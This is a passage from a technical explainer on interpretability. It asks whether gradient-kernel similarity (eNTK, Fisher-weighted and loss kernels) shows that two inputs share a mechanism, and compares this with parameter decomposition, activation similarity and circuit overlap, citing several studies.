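Charpiat and colleagues mention natural gradients as a remedy. These use the Fisher information matrix, $F$, to measure the size of a parameter step by how much it changes the network's outputs instead of how far the parameters move. For a network with one output and squared loss, $F$ is, up to a constant, the Gram matrix of the output gradients $g$ over a set of reference inputs, the same kind of matrix that TRAK inverts. The weighted kernel is $g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x')$.

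Rescaling a unit multiplies each gradient by a diagonal matrix $S$. In the table's middle case, $S$ has 10 for the first unit's incoming weights, 1/10 for its output weight and 1 elsewhere. The Fisher matrix becomes $SFS$, and the factors cancel:

$$(Sg)^\top (SFS)^{-1} (Sg') = g^\top F^{-1} g'.$$

The first difficulty is the size of $F$, which has $10^{16}$ entries for a network with 100 million parameters and would fill 40 million gigabytes. In almost all neural networks, $F$ also has no inverse, as *The Loss Kernel* explains. For example, in the small network we can raise the first unit's incoming weight by 1% and lower its output weight to compensate without changing any output, so $F$ is zero along that direction.

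A pseudo-inverse ignores such directions, so it is still defined, but if the $N$ reference inputs have linearly independent gradients, it makes the weighted kernel between any two of them exactly zero. With A, B, C and D as the reference set, even A and B would have a similarity of zero. The gradients are normally linearly independent in large networks, which usually have far more parameters than there are reference inputs. Damping restores the similarities, but the constant it adds doesn't rescale with the weights, so the result again depends on the scale of the weights.

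A compromise that takes less computation is to keep only the diagonal of $F$, which divides each gradient entry by its root-mean-square value over the reference inputs. Rescaling a unit multiplies the entry and its root-mean-square value by the same factor, so the cosines don't change. In the small network, they become 0.95 for A and B, 0.15 for A and C, 0.42 for A and D, and 0.45 for C and D. D's values are lower than before because D alone has nonzero derivatives for two of the weights, and the division magnifies entries that are rarely nonzero. The cosines can still change when parameters are mixed, such as by rotating the query and key weights.

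### Parameters that every input uses

A and C share no active unit, and their cosine of 0.11 comes entirely from the output bias $b$. If we shrink them to (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), they still use different units, but their cosine rises to 0.98 because the derivative with respect to $b$ is still 1 while all the others have become small. Leaving $b$ out of the gradient brings the cosine to 0.

Language models have many parameters of this kind. Every prediction passes through the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into token scores, and through normalisation layers, whose parameters rescale the activations of every token. Michaud and colleagues left out both when they clustered tokens. They excluded the normalisation layers because the gradients for those layers seemed to contain less information about the clusters in toy experiments.

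Lin's modular-addition transformer probably had a shared component too, since covering its four wave features took five leading eigenvectors. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* suggests that these eigenvectors mix the four waves with a "zero mode", a pattern with the same value on every input.

Baratin and colleagues subtracted the average gradient first, which removes such a pattern even when the parameters causing it are unknown. This centring cancels the output bias's contribution exactly, but also removes part of any mechanism that many inputs use. With A, B, C and D as the reference set, the cosine between A and D falls from 0.63 to -0.37, although both use the first unit. D's derivatives for that unit's nonzero weights happen to equal the average, so the subtraction reduces them to zero. A centred score therefore measures whether two inputs' gradients differ from the average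 in the same way, and a negative value is not evidence that the inputs use different mechanisms.

### The same predicted token

Loss gradients tend to be more similar for two texts with the same next token, because the output errors are then alike. Using output gradients instead removes the errors but only part of this effect. If $r(x)$ is the list of final activations and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, the score for that token is $u_t\cdot r(x)$. The signal therefore starts as $u_t$ whenever we backpropagate from the score of $t$, however the model arrived at its prediction. A model that copies a name in one text and a number in another may use the same mechanism for both, but the backpropagated signals start from different vectors.

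The class blocks in image classifiers raise the same difficulty. One control is to compare inputs only with others that have the same predicted class or token. Charpiat and colleagues describe a convenient output for this, a single number that combines all the class scores to compare the right class with the rest. A pair then stands out only if it scores higher than other pairs with the same prediction. If texts for which the model predicts "to" typically have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, a pair at 0.65 is unremarkable. This comparison might have helped split the "to" cluster in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

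*The Loss Kernel* uses the opposite control. It maps 10,000 photographs by similarity but removes the links between images with the same label, so a shared label can't by itself make two images neighbours. Neighbours with different labels are better evidence that the network responds to something else the images have in common. But that could still be a similar background or colour, so this control doesn't rule out plain resemblance between the inputs.

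### One unit reached by different inputs

Low values can also mislead. The network $f(x) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ has a single hidden unit, which does the same thing on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the two entries and passing on the total. The gradients with respect to the two incoming weights, the output weight and the bias, in that order, are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine is only 0.67 because the inputs have no nonzero entry in common, so the incoming weights contribute nothing to the dot product.

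Rescaling makes this much worse. If the output weight is 10 and both incoming weights are 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the cosine is 0.01. A researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the network treats the two inputs in almost unrelated ways.

The same error occurs in Lin's trained network for addition modulo 29. The first layer handles all the additions in the same way, but its kernel between any one addition and 784 of the other 840 is exactly zero, because those 784 differ from it in both numbers.

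Looking separately at the two factors of a layer's kernel, the similarity of the activations and the similarity of the backpropagated signals, can reveal the problem. In the single-unit network, the activation similarity at the first layer is 0, but the backpropagated signals are identical. For A and C in the network with two routes, the activation similarity is also 0, but the signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. The signals therefore distinguish two inputs that reach the same unit from two that reach different units. Because the signals also depend on the scale of the weights, comparing them is useful as a diagnostic but not as a replacement score.

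For language models, it also helps to leave out the input embeddings. Each token has its own row of the embedding matrix, so two texts with no token in common have orthogonal embedding gradients, unless the model reuses that matrix for its output. Later layers are more informative because they may represent different words in the same way.

### Units that barely respond to small changes

Like the sigmoid unit in the previous section, an attention head can depend heavily on weights even when its derivative with respect to them is close to zero. Suppose a head splits its attention between two earlier tokens and gives one of them the weight $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. At $s = 8$, that token gets 99.97% of the attention, but the derivative of $p$ with respect to $s$, which is $p(1-p)$, is only about 0.0003. Setting the query and key weights to zero would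 make $s$ zero and split the attention evenly, so these weights determine which token the head attends to.

The kernel multiplies two gradients, and if the head's attention is equally concentrated for both inputs, each gradient contains this small factor. The query and key weights then contribute over 500,000 times less to the kernel than they would at $s = 0$, other things being equal. This could be another reason Michaud and colleagues had trouble grouping tokens that the model predicts by copying, since copying relies on attention concentrated on one earlier position. They did not test this explanation.

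Inactive ReLUs are a more extreme case, because their derivative is exactly zero. Suppose a unit lowers the score for "dog" whenever an image contains whiskers, and its inactivity on two photographs of dogs helps the network label both correctly. The unit contributes nothing to either gradient. Charpiat and colleagues' theorem about equal gradients doesn't help here, because it covers only activities whose small changes affect the output.

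One fix is to average the derivative over several settings of the weights between zero and their trained values. For the attention head, averaging over $s$ from 0 to 8 gives 0.06, almost 200 times the derivative at $s = 8$. Averaging requires a separate gradient for each setting, and the result depends on the path from zero to the trained weights. The other fix is to ablate the part and measure the change in the output.

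It is unclear how often small changes mislead in practice. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to square each of five inputs, a task they chose because it makes the loss depend on the parameters in a complicated way. They used gradients to find one direction in parameter space for each input. Moving along a direction mainly changed the matching output, and other outputs began to change only after large moves. This encouraging result shows that the directions were specific, but gradients may still miss parts of a mechanism. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local methods work well because large models have more parameters than necessary, and they warn that some circuits in real models may behave differently.

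### Mechanisms that share weights

Networks can carry out more separate computations than they have units by letting the computations overlap, as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Chrisman and colleagues define circuit superposition as circuits sharing parameters or, more generally, occupying non-orthogonal directions in parameter space.

One toy network has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, and each output is a different weighted sum of the inputs. Several inputs therefore have to share each weight from a hidden unit to an output. A method that looks for directions in parameter space nevertheless found ten, one for each input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. These directions also gave the weights of the original sums with good accuracy ($r^2$ = 0.92). The ten computations are therefore identifiable even though they use many of the same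 parameters.

Whether two mechanisms use disjoint parameters is the wrong test of whether they are distinct. *The Loss Kernel* proves that two mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights have a covariance of zero, much as the eNTK is zero for outputs that depend on disjoint parameters. But it also says that real networks may not be organised this way, and that mechanisms may separate cleanly only after a change of coordinates. If they overlap in every coordinate system, changing coordinates would not separate them.

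Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more mechanisms than parameters. For example, among three mechanisms in a network with two parameters, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.5. Overlaps can be much smaller in large networks, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Superposition alone should therefore produce mostly small values. This makes superposition a strong reason to doubt that a cosine of 0.1 indicates partial sharing, but a weaker reason to doubt that 0.9 indicates substantial sharing.

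### Splitting the parameters into components

If mechanisms overlap in the weights, one can try to find the mechanisms first and then check which of them each input uses. Parameter decomposition aims to do this by writing a network's parameter vector as a sum of components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require that the components add up to the original parameters, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. Under this definition, components can share weights and need not be orthogonal.

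Braun and colleagues' method estimates from gradients how much each component matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Like the kernel, the estimates can miss saturated units, but running the reduced network provides a check that the kernel lacks. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. Braun and colleagues treated the biases as one component that is active on every input, instead of decomposing them.

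*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that scales better, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each an outer product of two lists of numbers, and tests them with random partial ablations. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended this method to language models in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step copying circuit in a toy model and found pieces of GPT-2-small that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

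*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each rank-one piece and each token position, a second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

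The requirement covers any combination of pieces because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one raises a score and the other lowers it by the same amount, removing either one alone changes the score, but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both as in use.

The model ended up with about 10,000 active pieces and used an average of 205 at each position. One direct way to compare two inputs is therefore to count the pieces that both use. If each input used 205 pieces at random, they would share about four. The real baseline must be higher, because some pieces are used far more often than others. Nearly half of the 205 are in the last layer, so counting by layer would help distinguish a shared computation from a shared type of output.

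The decomposition is still approximate. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raises it to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search fairly well, but the difference between its outputs and the original model's grows about thirtyfold when the search is eight times longer. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

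Counting shared pieces can also overstate or understate how similar the mechanisms behind two inputs are. In some decompositions, a single piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its input, and the researchers added a training penalty to discourage this. They also found two pairs of attention pieces with largely overlapping roles, so two inputs could use different pieces for much the same job.

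A mechanism may consist of several pieces, which raises the question of whether gradient similarity can show which pieces belong together. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment by Mayner at the interpretability company Goodfire, grouped the pieces of 20 decomposed toy networks in several ways and scored each grouping, with 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 for chance. Grouping pieces that are important on the same inputs scored 0.99. Grouping by a Fisher-based cosine between the pieces' effects on the output scored -0.01, and grouping by K-FAC, a fuller approximation to the Fisher matrix that also takes activations into account, scored 0.25.

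These toy networks favour the winning method because each mechanism handles one input feature, so its pieces are important together. On another benchmark, where such co-occurrence carried no information, the Fisher-based cosine scored 0.36 and co-occurrence scored about 0. The experiment shows that a measure based on the Fisher matrix can miss the mechanisms entirely, but it doesn't test the Fisher-weighted kernel directly, because Mayner compared parts of networks, not inputs.

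Mayner also grouped the pieces of the 67-million-parameter model. In one test, the model had to continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Removing the groups based on co-occurrence lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for the K-FAC groups. But removing the co-occurrence groups also disrupted unrelated text much more, so some of their advantage may come from including pieces the model needs for almost everything.

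### Checks before treating a score as evidence

The checks below are in order of increasing effort. The first four apply mainly to high scores, the fifth to low ones and the last to both.

1. Compute the score for many other pairs, including pairs with the same predicted class or token.
2. Rescale some units without changing the function, or divide each gradient entry by its typical size, and see whether the ranking of neighbours survives.
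3. Leave out the biases, embeddings, unembedding and normalisation parameters. Then find out which layers supply the rest of the score, since a value that comes almost entirely from the last layers may reflect only the output.
4. Compare the score with a simple measure of resemblance between the raw inputs, such as shared words or pixel distance. Near-duplicates will score high under almost any measure.
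5. If the score is low, compare the activations and the backpropagated signals separately, and look for saturated or inactive units that larger changes would affect.
6. Using only the first input, find the parts of the network whose removal changes its output. Remove the same parts while running the second input, and compare the effect with that on control inputs that have the same prediction but low scores. Removing random parts of similar overall importance shows how much of the effect is general damage.

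In the network with two routes, removing the first unit lowers the output from 2 to 0 on A and from 2 to 1 on D, and leaves it at 2 on C. These outputs are the same however the unit is scaled, but the cosine between A and D was 0.63, 0.70 or 0.98 depending on the scaling.

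## How does it compare with other measures of shared computation?

Removing parts of a network and checking how the output changes takes a lot of work, so researchers who want to compare thousands of inputs usually rely on a similarity score. The main alternatives to the eNTK are activation similarity, the loss kernel and circuit overlap. None of them has clearly better evidence that it detects a shared mechanism, but they fail in different ways and require very different amounts of computation.

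| Measure | What gives two inputs a high score | Computation for each input |
|---|---|---|
| eNTK | A parameter change that raises one output also raises the other | One forward and one backward pass per output |
| Activation similarity | The neurons in a chosen layer respond alike | One forward pass |
| Loss kernel | The two losses rise and fall together as the parameters vary at random | One forward pass through each of several thousand perturbed networks |
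| Circuit overlap | The two outputs depend on the same connections between components | Several forward and backward passes, or one forward pass per connection |

### Activation similarity

After training, last-layer activation similarity still approximated the kernel well in Long's convolutional networks trained on digits, but not in the other networks. Long measured this by taking the cosine between a table of kernel values and a table of activation similarities for the same test images.

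Two tables can agree closely overall and still disagree about particular pairs. Long compared the raw values without subtracting their averages, and ReLU activations are never negative, so a shared positive component can dominate both tables. For example, if the entries of two tables vary independently around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the cosine between the tables is about 0.997, even though their rankings of the pairs are unrelated.

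Long also trained a support vector machine on each measure. In most cases the last-layer activations gave nearly the same accuracy as the kernel. But for the convolutional network that separated 5s from 6s, the kernel was substantially more accurate even though the two tables agreed well. On cats and dogs the tables differed, and the kernel was more accurate for part of training, but the activations later reached the same accuracy. How well the tables agreed over a whole dataset therefore did not reliably predict whether the two measures would give similar accuracy.

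Activation similarity also depends on the scale of the weights. In the earlier network with two routes, the hidden activations are (2, 0) on input A and (1, 1) on input D, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Dividing the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its output weight by 10 lowers the cosine to 0.10, while the reverse change raises it to 0.995. The normalised kernel for this pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.98 under the same changes, so activation similarity was less stable than the kernel in this example.

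In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's gradients with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. For each of 500 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning, they computed the cosine between the embeddings and the cosine between the loss gradients in Llama-2-7B. They took the gradients only with respect to the parameters of a small trainable adapter added to the model. The two cosines correlated poorly. The researchers conclude that inputs with similar meanings need not change a model in similar ways during training.

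The result is weaker evidence about mechanisms. Two paraphrases have different next tokens, so their loss gradients can differ even if the model processes both in the same way. Output gradients might have correlated better with the embeddings.

Sridharan and colleagues also split training data into clusters, trained one adapter on each cluster, and sent each test question to a single adapter. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on a mixture of four kinds of text and on a mathematics benchmark.

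| How they formed the clusters | Mixed data | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| By embedding | 53.3% | 32.9% |
| By loss gradient | 59.1% | 46.8% |

The gradient clusters did best, although part of the advantage may come from a more elaborate clustering procedure. The comparison shows that loss gradients help predict which examples a model can usefully learn from together. Loss gradients measure something close to this by definition, and examples can be useful to learn from together without sharing a mechanism.

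At a coarser level, embeddings and gradients gave similar results. Choosing an adapter for a new question by the closest average embedding was 95.1% accurate, while using the closest average gradient was 96.4% accurate but took about 400 times as long. Embeddings can apparently separate broad groups, such as stories and computer code, even when they poorly predict the gradient similarity of two particular sentences.

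### How the loss kernel works

The eNTK describes the effect of an infinitely small parameter change. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland instead change the parameters by finite random amounts, favouring changes that keep the training loss low, and check whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. Write $\theta^*$ for the trained parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the total training loss. They draw parameters from the distribution

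$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\!\Bigl(-\beta L(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution avoids parameters with a high loss, and $\gamma$ sets how closely it stays around the trained network. The loss kernel is the covariance of the two losses under this distribution:

$$K_{\text{loss}}(x,x')=\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta\sim p}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x),\,\mathcal{L}_\theta(x')\bigr].$$

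Dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation between -1 and 1.

Nobody can compute this covariance exactly for a real network, so Adam and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start from the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of training data.
3. Move the parameters slightly back towards their trained values, and add random noise to each of them.
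4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, discarding the early results.
5. After each later repetition, record the loss on every input of interest.
6. Compute the covariance between the recorded losses of each pair of inputs.

An experiment on an ImageNet classifier used 15 such chains and recorded the losses on 10,000 images 500 times per chain. This required 75 million forward passes, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. But the method saves memory because it never has to store a gradient for each image. The recorded losses fit in 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes each.

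### The link to gradients

For small perturbations, the loss kernel reduces to a formula in loss gradients. Let $\delta$ be the random change in the parameters and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, and write $g$ and $g'$ for the loss gradients on the two inputs. To first order, the losses change by $g\cdot\delta$ and $g'\cdot\delta$, and the covariance of these two changes is

$$K_{\text{loss}}(x,x')\approx g^\top\Sigma\,g'.$$

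If $\beta$ is zero, the training loss does not affect the perturbations, which have the same spread in every direction. Then $\Sigma=I/\gamma$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The loss kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' loss gradients, divided by $\gamma$, and its normalised version is the cosine similarity of those gradients.

With the low-loss term included, suppose the training loss near $\theta^*$ is a quadratic bowl, $L(\theta^*)+\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Substituting this into the distribution gives

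$$p\propto\exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)\,\delta\Bigr).$$

This is a Gaussian distribution with covariance $(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so

$$K_{\text{loss}}(x,x')\approx g^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g'.$$

This is the influence-function formula with damping $\gamma/\beta$, up to a constant factor. The loss kernel therefore shrinks gradient components along directions in which the training loss rises steeply, including components that many inputs share. A larger $\gamma$ makes the kernel closer to the plain inner product of the gradients.

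The formula also suggests how much the low-loss term contributed on ImageNet. That experiment used $\gamma$ = 4,000 and a weight of 20 on the average training loss, rather than the total. In a direction where the average loss has curvature $h$, the two terms contribute $20h$ and 4,000, so the low-loss term is larger only where $h$ exceeds 200. Curvature that high is probably rare. If so, the perturbations had nearly the same spread in most directions, and the result may have been close to a loss-gradient cosine. However, a typical parameter would then have moved by about 0.016, and the first-order approximation may fail when millions of parameters move at once. Comparing the loss kernel with gradient cosines on the same network would settle this, but Adam and colleagues report no such comparison.

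The loss kernel clearly differs from loss-gradient similarity on inputs that the network fits perfectly. Under squared loss, the loss gradient of such an input is zero, but a small parameter change $\delta$ can still raise its loss by about $\frac{1}{2}(\nabla_\theta f\cdot\delta)^2$. If $\delta$ is Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, the correlation between two such losses is approximately the square of the normalised eNTK. In the network with two routes, the correlation would be 0.93 for A and B, 0.40 for A and D, and 0.01 for A and C. The loss kernel therefore retains information about the output gradients that loss-gradient similarity loses. Squaring removes the sign, though, so two inputs whose outputs always move in opposite directions would also have a correlation of 1.

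### Bayesian influence functions

The loss kernel generalises a data-attribution method, the Bayesian influence function. This method measures how the loss on $x$, averaged over a whole distribution of parameters instead of taken from one trained network, would change if training example $x'$ counted for slightly more. Giving $x'$ more weight shifts the distribution towards parameters where the loss on $x'$ is low. If the loss on $x$ also tends to be low there, the average loss on $x$ falls. The rate of change is exactly minus the covariance of the two losses, so it has the opposite sign to the loss kernel.

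The covariance exists even when the Hessian has no inverse. *The Loss Kernel* credits Kreer and colleagues with adapting the Bayesian method to ordinary trained networks by restricting the distribution to the neighbourhood of $\theta^*$. They use it to trace an output to training examples, so one of the two inputs must come from the training set. Adam and colleagues drop this requirement because they want to know which inputs a network treats alike, whether or not it was trained on them.

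### Evidence for the loss kernel

Adam and colleagues prove that the loss kernel is zero between inputs from two tasks that the network solves with separate parameters. If the loss on each training example depends on only one of the two sets of parameters, the total loss is a sum of two parts, one for each set. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the distribution $p$ splits into two independent distributions. The losses on inputs from different tasks then vary independently, so their covariance is zero.

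This result needs a stronger assumption than its counterpart for the eNTK, which is zero whenever two outputs depend on separate parameters, whatever the rest of the training data look like. Suppose two inputs have loss gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), but other training examples use both parameters together, so that

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\beta$ = 1 and a negligible $\gamma$, the formula for the quadratic bowl gives a loss kernel of -1/3. The loss on the other examples is easiest to keep low if one parameter falls when the other rises, and this links the losses on two inputs that share no parameters. Constraints from other data can therefore produce a nonzero loss kernel.

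To test the prediction, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. Among 10,000 inputs, the covariances for pairs from different tasks fell in a narrow range around zero, while those for pairs from the same task were much larger. A map of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

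This was an easy test because additions and divisions shared no input or answer tokens, which would help many similarity measures separate them. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the transformer uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks. The experiment confirms that the loss kernel can distinguish two tasks, but doesn't test whether the kernel can distinguish two mechanisms within one task.

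The ImageNet experiment used a richer reference, the WordNet hierarchy, which places each of the 1,000 classes under broader categories such as "dog" and "animal". Among photographs with a different label, each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours shared its broader categories more often than chance would predict, especially for photographs from very specific classes. On the map, animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. An untrained network showed almost no such structure. During training, the split between animals and objects appeared first and a cluster of dogs soon after.

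The hierarchy groups classes by meaning, but photographs of related classes also tend to look alike, which could explain part of the result. At low $\gamma$, neighbours tended to have the same average colour, while at high $\gamma$ they tended to belong to related classes. By the approximation above, a high $\gamma$ brings the loss kernel closer to a loss-gradient cosine, so plain gradients might reveal much of the same hierarchy.

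Adam and colleagues excluded neighbours with the same label because noise in the output layer raises or lowers the losses of a whole class together. The effect is so strong that ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label. Losses within a class can therefore be highly correlated before the network has learned anything.

In another experiment, they trained the classifier with 1,000 wrongly labelled images. The losses on these images varied more under perturbation, with an average variance of 2.14 compared with 1.11 for the others. Ranking images by this variance put a wrongly labelled image above a correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. To first order, the variance is a weighted squared length of the image's loss gradient, so this result resembles TracIn's success at finding wrong labels. Neither result tests how well the method measures similarity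 between two images.

Adam and colleagues describe the loss kernel as a way to generate hypotheses, since a correlation between losses doesn't show what causes it. Its advantages over the eNTK are that it covers changes of finite size and takes the low-loss region into account. No one has yet tested whether these advantages make it a better guide to mechanisms.

### Do similar circuits mean similar mechanisms?

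Circuits describe a mechanism more directly than the kernel does, because researchers check them by ablating the rest of the model. In language models, a circuit is usually a set of edges, the connections that carry information from one attention head or MLP to a later one. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

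Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find the circuit for each variant of a task. For every edge, they estimated how much the output would change if activity from a contrasting prompt replaced the activity passing along it. They averaged these estimates over the prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. The overlap between two variants' circuits was only weakly related to whether each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts:

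| Pair of circuits | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Two random sets of 5% of the edges | 0.026 |
| Transfer in neither direction (7 pairs) | 0.45 (median) |
| Transfer in one direction (86 pairs) | 0.55 (median) |
| Transfer in both directions (43 pairs) | 0.54 (median) |
| From two halves of the same variant's prompts | 0.58 |

Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts differ in many edges, so an overlap of 0.55 is not by itself a sign of different mechanisms. Overlap was more informative within one series of variants, in which Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. Circuits for questions about neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance.

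Some of the seven failures in both directions are much clearer than others. For questions about the third and eighth boxes, using the other variant's circuit lowered the recovered share of the model's behaviour by 12 percentage points in one direction and 54 in the other. For the fourth and eighth boxes, one of the losses was 5.9 points, barely above the 5.3-point threshold that Rai and colleagues set to allow for noise. That threshold accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts, not from extracting the circuits again.

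### Different circuits for the same computation

Extracting circuits again makes a large difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They divided words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

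The circuits looked specialised, because those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands. But the gap was small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found in only one band's circuits did anything specific to that band:

- They added these edges to the edges common to all conditions. Accuracy on the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the edges' own band.
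- In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.
- About 90% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of its three extractions.

This pattern has been called phantom specialisation. A model can have several routes that do the same job, and small differences in the prompts can determine which of them the extraction keeps.

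They also replaced the model's internal activity at the last position of a prompt with the activity from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But activity close to the output may already contain the answer, and swapping it would then switch the output whatever mechanism had produced that answer. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

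To check that the tests behind this negative result could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still miss very small differences in the Pythia models, as well as differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

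These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues because the two groups changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt and varied only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed the form, for example by replacing people's names with letters, and in three models neither circuit worked for the other version. In Llama-3.1-8B, those two circuits had an overlap of 0.38, almost the same as the overlap between two circuits from the same band in the largest Pythia model. The Pythia circuits, however, worked equally well on each other's prompts. The comparison is rough because the models and extraction methods differ, but it shows that an overlap of 0.38 is, by itself, little evidence of whether two circuits will work on each other's prompts.

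The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words had only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same number of edges, so differences in circuit size can't explain their results. However, the same number of edges may be enough for one variant and too few for another.

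### Grouping inputs by attribution

Averaging scores over many prompts hides differences between them, so Rai and colleagues also compared individual inputs. They scored every edge separately for each input and recorded which edges made up 99% of the total score. They then compressed these records and clustered them with a standard algorithm. This is similar to clustering tokens by their gradients, but with edges in place of parameters.

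The two methods also share some mathematics. The edge scores multiply a change in activation by a gradient of the output, much as each entry of the parameter gradient is the product of an activation and a backpropagated signal. But the edge scores use the change from a contrasting prompt, which removes activity the two prompts share. The edge-scoring method also averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts, which makes it less likely to overlook saturated units.

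When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The clusters also separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the task of naming the person who receives something, all prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. For the task with boxes, 87% to 99% did, compared with 50% expected from random assignment.

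These variants differ in their wording or in the position of the answer, so the clusters could partly reflect the form of the prompt. A better test is whether each cluster's circuit works mainly for one variant. This was clearly true for four of the seven pairs and weakly true for a fifth, while random groups of prompts showed such a split for two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Attribution seems to detect large differences in mechanism within a task, but not subtle ones. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

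### Can circuits serve as ground truth for the kernel?

Testing whether a high kernel value indicates a shared mechanism requires an independent way to tell which inputs share one. A circuit that works for two inputs doesn't prove that they do, although circuits are the obvious candidate for such a test. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit for a mixture of additions and questions about boxes in Llama-3.1-8B, but it had simply combined the parts needed for each task. This joint circuit recovered 0.92 of the model's behaviour on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for additions alone scored -0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on the additions.

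A network can also use the same components in different ways for two inputs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, recording both the components involved and the signals passed between them. On the task of naming the recipient, the circuits fell into distinct groups, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues gave a model the same task in several languages, it reused many components, but the signals were often specific to one language, a difference that counting shared components would miss. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits from one group work for another, so these groups may exaggerate the differences in what the model computes.

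The method used to find a circuit also affects how independent the circuit is of the kernel. Most methods for large models estimate the importance of edges from gradients, so their circuits may agree with the kernel partly because both rely on the same derivatives. Ablating each edge directly avoids this problem but takes one forward pass per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges while the larger models have about a million. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured edges by direct intervention, and their full set of extractions took about 736 GPU-hours.

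Circuit comparisons also depend on how strictly researchers evaluate a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, even those the circuit-finding method rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Such a lenient test could make almost any two inputs appear to share a mechanism.

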